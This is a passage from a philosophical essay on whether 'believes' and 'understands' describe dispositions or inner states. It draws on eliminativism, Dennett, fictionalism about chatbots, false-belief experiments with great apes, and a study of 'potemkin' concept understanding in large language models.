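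These complaints are serious if "believes" belongs to a theory of how the mind works, but they matter much less if it is a word for describing people. The word "brittle" is no help in explaining most of chemistry, but this is no reason to think that nothing is brittle. Even a theory doesn't have to be abandoned because it doesn't fit into a larger one. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* points out that classical genetics has not reduced to molecular genetics, and that this is no argument for eliminating it. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which don't cease to exist because quantum physics fails to vindicate our ordinary ideas about them.

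### The reply from dispositions

Someone who is neutral about basis rejects the first premise. When we say that Henry believes the keys are in the refrigerator, we mean that he will go there when he needs the car, tell his wife to look there, and be surprised if he finds only milk. If the sentence doesn't imply a separate item inside Henry, the absence of such an item doesn't refute it. Bogdan (2015) reaches a similar conclusion by treating commonsense psychology as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about one another, which doesn't presuppose any particular architecture of the mind. He says this also undercuts philosophers who hope that science will vindicate beliefs by finding them.

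Ramsey and colleagues discuss a narrower reply, which they credit to Ned Block and the philosopher Frank Jackson. It identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity in its hidden units when given that proposition as input. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such dispositions do last, but aren't separate states that can act independently of one another. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to identify each belief with a part or property of the network. A neutral reader doesn't want to do that, because she means Henry's dispositions to act, speak and think.

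Henry's forgetting is easier for her to explain than it looks. If he has forgotten where the keys are and nothing else, then one thing has changed in what he can tell us and find. It doesn't follow that only one thing has changed in his brain. The two networks have different weights throughout, yet they agree on the sixteen propositions they share, and what B's extra training added was a correct answer to a seventeenth. "B has learned that fish have eggs" is a good description of this, and nobody could get it by comparing the weights one at a time. (Neither network believes anything on the neutral reading, since answering coded questions is all it can do. The argument concerns people whose memories work in the same way.)

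Churchland aimed a story about alchemy at functionalists, but it also bears on this reply. Alchemists believed that spirits gave metals their properties. They thought a metal was shiny and could melt because the spirit mercury ensouled it. When chemistry began to displace their theory, a determined alchemist could have said that being ensouled by mercury was just a matter of being disposed to reflect light, turn liquid when heated, and so on. Nobody could have refuted him, but he would only have been protecting a bad theory. Churchland suspected that philosophers were doing the same for belief.

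The suspicion is justified if the neutral reader is giving "believes" a new and safer meaning, but not if she is describing the meaning it already had. Chemists never concluded that nothing is shiny, because "shiny" never implied anything about spirits. So the question is whether "believes" is more like "shiny" or "ensouled by mercury". Ryle's examples support the first comparison, while the eliminativist's best evidence for the second comes from people like Alice.

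### Which of Alice's reasons was at work

Alice wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it from her office. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be there. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense allows that when she went to the office, she may have gone only to talk to him, even though she might have gone to send the e-mail if she hadn't wanted to talk to him. Both desires dispose her to go, so a dispositional account needs something else to identify which one she acted on.

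Asking whether she would have gone if she hadn't wanted to see her assistant doesn't settle why she went. She might still have gone, since the e-mail would have been reason enough. The idle desire would then have become active, like Martin's electro-fink.

But arriving at the office is only part of what Alice did. If she went to see her assistant, she probably chose a time when he would be in, went to his door before her own desk, and thought on the way about what to say to him. If he had phoned to say he was ill, she would have had to stop and consider whether the e-mail was worth the trip. If she was going to send e-mail, she might have walked on after the same call without a pause. A neutral reader can use all of this, because dispositions to think count as well as dispositions to act. "She is going to see her assistant", like Ryle's "The bird is migrating", describes a journey by the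 larger pattern it belongs to.

An employment tribunal may have to settle a question of this kind when a manager has dismissed a worker who was often late and had also complained about safety. The tribunal can ask whether the manager dismissed other people who were late, and whether he had put up with this worker's lateness until the complaint.

What people say about their own reasons is weaker evidence. Owens describes an experiment in which Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a pill with no active ingredient. As the experimenters had predicted, people who expected the pill to relieve their symptoms took longer to fall asleep, and people who expected it to worsen their symptoms fell asleep sooner. Someone who is still wide awake after taking what he thinks is a calming pill may infer that his thoughts must be unusually troubling, while someone who thinks the pill is keeping him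 awake can stop worrying about his thoughts. When asked for explanations, people mentioned how troubling their thoughts had been, but they didn't believe that the pill had anything to do with it. So a neutral reader can't conclude that Alice's reason was the one she would give.

Ramsey and colleagues give a harder example. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler says that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train, Clouseau infers that he is lying. Clouseau may have relied on either belief or on both. The inference takes only a moment, so there is no journey to examine, but we could ask what went through his mind. Suppose, though, that two Clouseaus are alike in everything they do and think, and in everything they are disposed to do and think. A neutral reader has to say that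 one could not have relied on the belief about the hotel and the other on the belief about the train, because no difference between them would make this true.

This isn't a serious problem, because Ramsey and colleagues claim only that such questions *typically* have a determinate answer. But an eliminativist can fairly reply that we often assume there is an answer even when nobody could ever find it, as when we wonder whether a dead friend helped us out of kindness or out of guilt. If she is right, we commit ourselves to something when we explain an action with "because" that we don't when we say what someone believes. If our memories were like Network A's, some of our explanations would have nothing to make them true, but it would still be true that Clouseau believes the hotel is closed.

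### Beliefs as patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett looked for a position between Churchland's and Fodor's. Fodor thought beliefs are real only if the brain contains corresponding structures, written in a "language of thought". Dennett thought a belief could be real in the way a pattern is real.

Dennett explained this with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. We could send someone the picture by listing the colour of all 900 dots, but stating the rule is much shorter. If a few dots are the wrong colour, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is still shorter. If enough are wrong, it is no shorter than listing every dot. He says that data contains a pattern if some description of it is more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought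 of that description.

On this view, beliefs belong to a pattern in what people do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He calls this method the *intentional stance*. One of his examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move, we could calculate the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or work out its best move. The second method will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. Similarly, we don't need to trace the signals from a man's eyes to his muscles to predict that he will duck if we throw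 a brick at him.

A pattern of this kind doesn't need a separate part of the brain for each belief, so Network A is not evidence against it. Dennett concedes to Churchland that neuroscience will be able to predict some of what the intentional stance fails to predict. But if a neuroscientific description is nearly as long as a list of what every neuron does, few people will use it instead of talking about beliefs.

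Dennett also thinks that beliefs, understood in this way, have causal powers. A restaurant in New York that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window may draw a crowd. The same sign may draw far fewer people in Tokyo, where fewer will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's meaning will matter more than changing the colour of its letters. In his view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a cause.

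Dennett's view is close to the neutral reading, but it adds an account of what beliefs are and makes prediction the test of whether something has them. As *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) puts it, any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Block's robot passes this test easily. A neutral reader can still deny that the robot has beliefs if she thinks that "believes", like "understands", cannot apply to something that runs on a lookup table.

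Dennett also accepts that there may be no fact about which of two sets of beliefs a person has. Brown and Jones interpret Ella differently, and their predictions are equally good in the long run but go wrong on different occasions. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count it as one of his misses, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks that even then there need be no deeper fact that makes Brown's interpretation the true one. A neutral reader would want to know what Ella was liable to do in the weeks before, and can expect the answer to favour one interpretation more often than Dennett expects. The reader can't expect this in every case, because Ryle's "ordinarily" also allows for exceptions.

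### Make-believe about minds and chatbots

Toon agrees that we can go on talking about beliefs whatever scientists find inside our heads, because he thinks the inner world was a useful fiction all along. He draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks us to imagine Italy as a boot, but only to tell us where a real town is. In the same way, Toon thinks, we imagine that desires inside Alice push her towards the office, in order to say something about Alice herself. *Mental Fictionalism*, a critique of this account, suggests that its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits.

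For the fictionalist, the desire that led to Alice's trip and the one that didn't are both parts of a story. If nothing settles which was which, that may just be a gap in the story, like what Sherlock Holmes had for breakfast on a day Conan Doyle doesn't describe. For the neutral reader, "She went to see her assistant" is literally true if Alice was disposed in the right ways.

Critics also object that fictionalism undermines itself, because imagining and pretending are mental states too. They call this "cognitive collapse". Toon argues in *Fictionalism and intentionality* that a fictionalist can avoid it. The problem doesn't arise on the neutral reading, since on that reading people literally do pretend and imagine.

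In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) applies Walton's theory of make-believe to machines. On the theories of meaning he considers, words mean something only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows social conventions, or has the right causal connections to the things the words refer to. He argues that existing chatbots meet none of these conditions, so their output is literally meaningless. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. To explain this, Mallory proposes that users treat the chatbot as a character in a game of make-believe and use the game to learn about the real world.

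Weizenbaum took his secretary's request to be alone with his program as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that she had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, so she was probably imagining an intelligent listener, not believing in one. He says imagining and believing differ largely in how they interact with a person's other attitudes, including her desires and her response to evidence. Someone who reads mental-state terms as neutral descriptions of dispositions would look at much the same things.

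Mallory's fictionalism is about what chatbots' words mean. It leaves the secretary's own beliefs alone, and he doesn't rule out that the network inside a chatbot represents things. A neutral reader parts from him over the premise that chatbots rarely have anything like intentions or beliefs. She would want to test this by finding out what they can do and how consistently they do it. (Interpretationists, who hold that a system has a belief if ascribing it is part of the best overall interpretation of its behaviour, would test language models in a similar way.)

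### What eliminativists and neutral readers disagree about

If human memory turns out to work like Network A, an eliminativist will say that "Clouseau believes the hotel is closed" is false, and a neutral reader will say that it is true. But they can agree about everything in Clouseau's brain, and about what he would do if the butler produced a hotel bill. They disagree about what the sentence means. Both should call it false if it means that a separate state in Clouseau has a certain content and can cause things on its own, and true if it means that he is disposed to act, talk and reason in certain ways. Some readers took Ryle for an eliminativist, but he thought sentences like this one describe dispositions.

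Someone who treats "belief" as a neutral description of a disposition can accept Churchland's forecast that neuroscience will give us a better way of describing one another. On this view, people would still have beliefs if we stopped using the word, just as glass would still be brittle if engineers replaced "brittle" with a more exact term.

What people mean by "believes" is partly an empirical question. Part of the evidence is what they take back when they learn something surprising, as the doctors in Putnam's example did with some of their polio diagnoses. We could describe Network A to people who have never studied philosophy, tell them that their neighbour's memory works like that, and ask whether the neighbour still believes that today is Tuesday. Probably few would say no. The case of the two Clouseaus would be a harder test. If most people insisted that one must have relied on the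 hotel and the other on the train, that would support Ramsey and colleagues' claim about what we mean when we give someone's reasons.

Such answers would need careful interpretation, because people may have theories about their words that don't match how they use those words. People who have heard that memory is like a filing cabinet may say that a belief must be kept somewhere, yet still judge whether Henry knows where the keys are by seeing where he looks. When their theory of a word conflicts with their use of it, the use is better evidence of its meaning. But they may never have had to decide what to say about anything like Network A, so their past use may not settle whether an eliminativist or a neutral reader has described the word's meaning correctly.

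## Apes that seem to know what others believe

We can ask Henry where he thinks the car keys are, but we can't ask an animal, and its behaviour can mislead us. In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, showed crowds a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for the sum of five and three, Hans would tap his hoof eight times. A committee of experts found no trickery, and Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away.

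The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then gave Hans questions that nobody present could answer. One person whispered a number in the horse's ear, a second whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Hans was nearly always wrong. Pfungst discovered that questioners leaned forward to watch the hoof and, without meaning to, raised their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them do it.

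Two explanations fitted all of Hans's earlier performances, so Pfungst created a situation in which they predicted different behaviour, which he could do without looking inside the horse. On the neutral reading, his result counts directly against "Hans understands addition", because those words imply that Hans can add whether or not the questioner knows the answer.

### The man and the haystacks

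It is harder to test whether an animal understands what someone else believes. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states *theory of mind*, and they often test it in children with a story about two dolls. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child is then asked where Sally will look. Sally's belief has to be false, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is. Children usually pass only after the age of four.

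Apes had failed versions of this test in which they had to choose between containers of food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues instead measured where apes looked, using a method that other researchers had developed for infants. They showed a film to 19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 7 orangutans and recorded each ape's gaze with an infrared eye-tracker.

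In the film, someone in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man, who has watched him hide, hits that haystack with a stick. The apes saw this happen once with each haystack, and then saw one of two test versions:

- The man watches Kong hide in the left haystack and then move to the right one. The man goes indoors, and Kong runs away.
- The man watches Kong hide in the left haystack and goes indoors. Kong moves to the right haystack and then runs away.

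The researchers swapped left and right for some apes. In both versions, the man comes back with his stick and walks towards the middle, and the film ends before he hits anything. The ape has seen that both haystacks are empty. The man should expect Kong on the right in the first version and on the left in the second, so an ape who always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would look in the correct place in only one version.

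Thirty of the 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of these looked first at the one where he had last seen Kong. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. In a second film, Kong stole a stone and hid it under one of two boxes. Of 30 apes, 22 looked at a box, and 17 of these looked first at the one where the man should have expected the stone. A result like that would occur by chance 1.6% of the time. For the 29 apes who saw both films, the probability of the combined result by chance is about one in a thousand.

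Krupenye and colleagues also guarded against the kind of cue that had helped Hans. The man wore a cap in the haystack film, and in both films he kept his eyes on a marker halfway between the two hiding places. Twelve adults who saw only his approach or reach guessed which side he would choose. They were right 47.9% of the time for the haystacks and 56.2% for the boxes, and neither rate was reliably different from chance.

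The effect was weaker when the researchers showed the haystack film to the same apes again, with each ape now seeing the other version. Nineteen looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other, a split that could easily be chance. In another variant, Kong was the character with the false belief, but most of the apes stared at him and ignored the hiding places.

### Povinelli's logical problem

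The American psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that experiments like this can't show that an ape is thinking about anyone's beliefs. An ape can't observe a belief, so if she works out what the man believes, she has to start from something she can observe. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. The man was facing the left haystack with his eyes open when Kong went into it.
2. So he believes that Kong is in the left haystack.
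3. So he will go to the left haystack.

But an ape who followed a rule that went straight from the first step to the third would look at the same haystack at the same moment. Any test that a mind-reader could pass also seems to provide the cue that a rule-follower needs. This is called the *logical problem* because repeating such experiments with more apes wouldn't solve it. Krupenye and colleagues accept that their result fits, in principle, the rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

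Cecilia Heyes, a British psychologist, proposed a way to make progress. An animal first gets some experience with a pair of goggles that are either see-through or opaque but look the same from the outside. Researchers then test whether she expects someone else wearing them to be able to see. She has never watched anyone act in these goggles, so she can't have learned a rule about how people who wear them behave.

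*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reports a version of this test with 47 apes. An experimenter held food and other objects behind a white cloth barrier decorated with tinsel. Some apes learned that they could see through the barrier at close range, and others learned that they couldn't. The two kinds of barrier looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which Kong hides an object in a box while a man watches. The man goes behind the barrier, Kong moves the object to a second box and then takes it away, and the man comes back and reaches towards the boxes.

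The researchers scored each ape by subtracting the time it looked at the second box during the reach from the time it looked at the first, then dividing by the total. An ape who looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, while an even split would score zero. Apes who knew the barrier was opaque looked longer at the first box, where the man should still expect the object. Apes who knew it was see-through showed no reliable preference. A difference this large between the groups would occur by chance 3.3% of the time.

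This counts against any rule that mentions only what the man does, because he did the same things in front of both groups. But it doesn't exclude every rule. Kano and colleagues point out that a critic can revise the old rule to say that people search where they last had a clear line of sight to an object, and add that the apes learn from their own experience whether the barrier blocks that line.

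The result is also fragile. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and the two groups didn't differ in where they looked first. Attempts to repeat the original infant experiment have mostly succeeded when the person sees the object move and failed when he doesn't, even with adults. Since adults understand false beliefs, the looking measure must sometimes fail to detect that understanding. Kano and colleagues deliberately used the version that had been harder to replicate, and the apes who knew the barrier to be opaque replicated the earlier result.

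Dogs are good at reading people, but *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result on a test of this kind.

### Bonobos that point

An ape may follow a film with her eyes but be unable to act on what she has understood. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) reports that apes with a chance to help someone acted differently depending on whether that person's belief was true or false. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether apes would inform a person who lacked knowledge.

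Three male bonobos, Kanzi, Nyota and Teco, each sat opposite a man with three upturned cups between them. A second experimenter hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched, and a screen in front of the man either had a window or blocked his view. The second experimenter then removed the screen, and the man wondered aloud where the food was and waited ten seconds before choosing. Each bonobo had 24 trials with the window and 24 without. The odds that they would point to a cup were about three and a half times as high when the man hadn't seen where the food went, and they pointed sooner. Nyota also pointed more when the man was there than when nobody was, so Nyota wasn't just reaching for the food.

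Catherine Crockford, a primatologist who wasn't involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that it was valuable but that she would like to see it repeated with more animals. She said the result held for "at least two of three bonobos".

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, doubt that the bonobos thought the man was ignorant. They imagine that a witch has chained you in a dungeon and left the key outside the window. If a stranger walks past, you will bang on the glass and point to the key without any view about what he knows. Perhaps the bonobos expected a man who had seen the food to find it, and otherwise expected nothing in particular. Pointing would then still be worthwhile. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye say that other studies make their interpretation more likely, but concede that this experiment alone can't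 rule out the alternative.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers the simpler explanation that the bonobos may just have learned when pointing helps them get food. In practice trials they had learned that a man who watched the hiding would find the food without their help. When he hadn't watched and they didn't point, he would find it only one time in three. Townrow and Krupenye had looked for signs of learning and found none, but the three bonobos had years of experience with people and may have learned it long before. Tauzin's own study used more apes and a task they hadn't practised. The apes could adjust how they pointed, but unlike human infants, they didn't do so to help someone who was ignorant or mistaken.

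Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with symbols, had also taken part in an experiment about pretending, published in *Science* in February 2026. Researchers pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty glasses, pretended to pour the juice from one glass back into the jug, and asked him where the juice was. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, he pointed to the correct glass 68% of the time, though nobody rewarded him or told him whether he had chosen correctly. In WXXI News's *An ape, a tea party — and the ability to imagine* (2026), the philosopher Kristin Andrews said that Kanzi was showing imagination as well as pretence. If so, he could keep track of something he knew wasn't there, which he would also need to do to follow a false belief. But a critic could suggest that he pointed to the glass that nobody had picked up. Kanzi died in 2025, so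 nobody can test him again.

### Whether a rule is a rival to understanding

The dispute may seem to disappear on the neutral reading. If "She understands that the man has a false belief" leaves open what goes on inside the ape, it seems not to matter whether she has a belief about his belief or only follows a rule.

This matters because the rule about where people search covers so little. Suppose a neighbour shouts to the man that Kong has run off, or the man finds large footprints leading away from the haystack. He last saw Kong in the haystack, but anyone who understands what he now believes won't expect him to hit it. Someone who understands his original mistake will also expect him, for example, to warn his children away from the haystack and to be surprised when nothing jumps out, neither of which follows from the rule.

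A critic can add a clause for the neighbour and another for the footprints. If the clauses cover only some situations, the ape will go wrong in a new one that they don't cover, and an experiment can show this. If she keeps coping with new situations, she can't be using a separate rule for each, because she has had no chance to learn them. Block's lookup robot is different, because its programmers wrote an entry for everything in advance. The ape might have one very general rule, that people act on what they have found out, whether or not it is still true. But an ape who could apply this rule wherever it was relevant would understand false beliefs about as well as we do, and it would be odd to say that she was only following a rule.

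So the contrast becomes a difference in the range of her dispositions, which allows for intermediate cases. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill think that humans have a simple system that tracks where someone last encountered an object, and a more demanding one for beliefs in general. The simple system would be enough for the tests with haystacks and boxes. Kano and colleagues say that to detect its limits, researchers need to test beliefs about what an object is, not just where it is.

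Suppose an ape has seen the man's brother put on the Kong suit, but the man hasn't. The man watches Kong hide in the left haystack and then goes to look for his brother. An ape that tracks only where the man last encountered the individual in the suit should expect him to go to the left haystack, but an ape that understands that the man doesn't know Kong is his brother should not.

Royka and Santos's objection is also about what a bonobo would expect. They suggest testing whether bonobos expect an ignorant person to look for information, and whether bonobos are surprised if he finds food on his first try when it could be in any of fifty places. A bonobo with no view about what the person knew would have no reason to be surprised.

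On present evidence, we can say that apes understand a little about what others believe, much as Tanney says her dog knows a little French. They anticipate where a mistaken person will search, at least in some films, but they have mostly failed when they had to use the same understanding to choose food. Krupenye and colleagues call this an "implicit" understanding of belief, and a neutral reader can accept the word if it means that the understanding shows in where apes look but not in much else they do.

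### The realist's answer

A realist will say that this confuses the evidence with what it is evidence for. For the realist, the ape either has an inner state that represents the man's belief or doesn't, and a wide range of successes is only a good reason to think that it does. The researchers' own language is closer to this view. Townrow and Krupenye hope that future tasks will isolate "the cognitive representations" that let animals predict one another.

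The psychologist Andrew Whiten gave realists a useful argument. Suppose the man might come to have a false belief about Kong in five ways, and might do six things as a result. An ape who connected each cause directly to each effect would need 5 × 6 = 30 links. If she instead connected each cause to a single inner state that stood for his belief, and connected that state to each effect, she would need only 5 + 6 = 11. The more causes and effects an ape can connect, the more likely she is to have such a state.

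This is a good reason to expect some common state in an ape who copes with many new situations. But it doesn't show that "She understands what he believes" means that she has such a state. It also gives little reason to expect one in the apes studied so far, because the film experiments have tested little more than two causes and two effects, and an ape needs four links between those with or without a common state.

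The two views also treat failures differently. When apes fail to choose the right container, a realist can say that they fully understood what the other person believed but that excitement about the food kept them from acting on it. A neutral reader can say this too, since something may mask a disposition without removing it. But she then has to show that the understanding manifests itself in some other way, as Bernard's French does when he silently insults his visitors. For the realist, the understanding could exist without ever manifesting itself.

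### The dog and the oak tree

So far we have assumed that an ape has beliefs of her own, such as that Kong has gone. Some philosophers deny that any creature without language can have a belief with a definite content. Their favourite example comes from Norman Malcolm's "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972). A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands with his paws on the oak, barking up into the branches.

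Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog in his example thinks the cat went up the oak. He denied only that the dog has that *thought*, because he believed that having a thought requires language. Ryle similarly distinguished believing something from reciting it inwardly, which Malcolm's dog cannot do.

In "Rational Animals" (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what the dog is supposed to believe. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? With a person, we can usually find out. Tom may believe that the ice on the pond is thin without believing that the ice on the deepest pond in the county is thin, because he doesn't know which pond is deepest, and he can tell us so. The dog barks at the same trunk whichever description we choose. Davidson also doubted that a creature could believe anything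 about a tree unless it had many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

The dog's dispositions rule out some descriptions. If he would have run to the same trunk even with an older tree beside it, the oak's age has nothing to do with his belief. If he would bark just as readily up a telegraph pole after a cat, "tree" is probably too specific. "He thinks the cat is up there" may be the best description we can give. It is less definite than most of what we say about Tom, but it is enough to predict where the dog will bark and to explain why he is ignoring the maple. A small child who says that her mother is a lawyer may not have a very definite belief either.

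Davidson's second argument bears directly on the apes. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find that there isn't, I may be surprised. He thought this surprise involves realising that my belief was false, which requires the concept of a belief. He concluded that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and he thought only creatures with language have that concept.

The first step seems too strong. If the cat yowls from the maple, the dog can run to that tree and bark there. He has then corrected his mistake, but he need not have noticed that it was a mistake. Experiments might overturn the claim that the concept of belief depends on being able to talk. That claim would be hard to maintain if apes with no training in language turned out to cope with many kinds of false belief, including mistakes about who is inside the Kong suit.

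## Language models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

Some language models have explained a concept correctly but failed to apply it. An ape that looks towards the right haystack but can't tell us what a false belief is has the opposite problem. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it did so clearly and correctly. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, though it seemed to recognise this when asked about them.

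Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures *potemkins*, after the villages that were supposedly all façade. They measured how often seven models produced them. Those models are now old, so we can't infer from the figures how a 2026 model would do. But the paper's argument applies to any machine tested with an exam written for people.

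### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it). They asked each model to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They also gave the models three kinds of task that required using the concepts:

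- **Classification.** The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. For the biases, the researchers used 40 Reddit posts by people who wondered if they were overreacting, and went by the majority view of three psychologists.
- **Generation.** The model writes its own example under constraints. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
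- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it does or doesn't qualify, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. In classification, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the share so that a rate of 1 would match guessing. If a model defined "slant rhyme" correctly but misjudged three of ten pairs of words, its rate would be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The shares for generation and editing are not doubled.

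| Model | Classification rate | Classifications actually wrong | Generation rate | Editing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
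| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models classified more than 70% of the examples correctly, though an overall classification rate of 0.55 sounds as if they were usually wrong. This accuracy is still poor for models that can nearly always define the concept.

The models may have misapplied the concepts only because the tasks were hard. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in a stranger's account of a bad relationship, and even the psychologists needed a vote to settle the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but testing people on the same questions would have been a better response.

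### The second cousins

The researchers also devised a test that needs no human markers. A model answers one of a standard set of exam questions. If it is right, it writes and answers five related questions, then marks each answer in a separate exchange. It also has to write some slightly wrong answers, to check whether it simply marks every answer correct. A potemkin is any mark that differs from the expected one.

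In one example, a Claude model correctly said that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the speaker and the listener were third cousins, but later marked this answer wrong.

We can work out which answer was right:

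1. My father's grandfather is my great-grandfather, and your mother's grandfather is yours.
2. These two men were brothers, so they had the same parents.
3. Their parents are my great-great-grandparents and also yours.
4. People whose closest shared ancestors are their grandparents are first cousins. If the closest are great-grandparents they are second cousins, and if the closest are great-great-grandparents they are third cousins.

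So the model correctly answered "third cousins", then failed to recognise that answer as correct when marking it. In other cases the answer is wrong and the marking is right. The test misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and marks it correct, so the researchers regard the result as a lower bound. The average rate was 0.62 after doubling, so about 31% of the marks differed from those expected.

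In a simpler test of consistency, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so only 1–2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the test with the cousins, so its consistency about its own examples didn't make it reliable at grading its own answers.

### Why a few questions are usually enough

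Nobody can test a student on every possible poem to find out whether she understands what a haiku is. We can get by with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to every string of text that it counts as a valid use of the concept, and 0 to every other. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F* be the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

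> if *f* is in *F*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose that everyone who misunderstands "haiku" thinks either that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (it should be 5, 7 and 5) or that any three-line poem counts. A single poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone, because both groups would wrongly call it a haiku, so anyone who rejects it must understand the concept.

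Suppose a machine accepts a three-line poem as a haiku only if the first word begins with a vowel. People don't make this mistake. If our test poem begins with "The", the machine will correctly reject it. A student who understands haiku would give the same answer, but the machine's answer doesn't show that it understands haiku. An exam written for people is therefore informative about a machine only if the machine would make the same kinds of mistakes people do.

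An exam can test whether a model understands haiku even if the model misunderstands haiku in ways that no person would, as long as each of those ways leads to a wrong answer somewhere in the exam. So we can write exams for machines once we have some idea of how they go wrong, much as Pfungst designed new questions for Clever Hans.

The definition is also stricter than ordinary usage, since it implies that anyone who would misjudge even one poem has misunderstood what a haiku is. Ryle expected a man who knows French to cope with most ordinary tasks in the language, not all of them. The rates in the table matter more to a neutral reader than the fact that no model was perfect.

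### Whether such a model understands

Ryle's test for long division also depends on how people fail, since boys who can't divide don't get twenty varied problems right. But he would not have accepted a definition alone as proof of understanding, and that is all a model provides if it can define slant rhyme but can't produce an example.

Mancoridis and colleagues concede that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before we credit her with understanding it. So they also tried requiring a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether models that met this requirement then answered ten more questions correctly. The extra requirement helped only modestly. But ten in a row is a high standard: a model that was right nine times out of ten would meet it only about a third of the time, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35.

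People usually learn to use a concept before they can define it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about grammar. A person's good definition of a concept is therefore strong evidence that they can use it. The models in the study, however, could often define a concept without being able to use it reliably.

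These models recognised examples much better than chance, so it is true that they partly understood the concepts, in the way that Tanney's dog knows a little French. But "partly understood" is a poor inference ticket. If we hear that a student partly understands slant rhyme, we expect her to manage the obvious cases and struggle with the definition. We would have been wrong to expect this of the models.

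The suggestion that we have no word for this profile has some merit. "Potemkin" doesn't quite fit, since it suggests that there is nothing behind the façade. A neutral reader can instead say that the model defines slant rhymes reliably, recognises them fairly often and writes them badly. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform. A new word would be useful if many models had the same profile, but even these seven differed a good deal. Claude-3.5 failed 23% of the generation tasks, and Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

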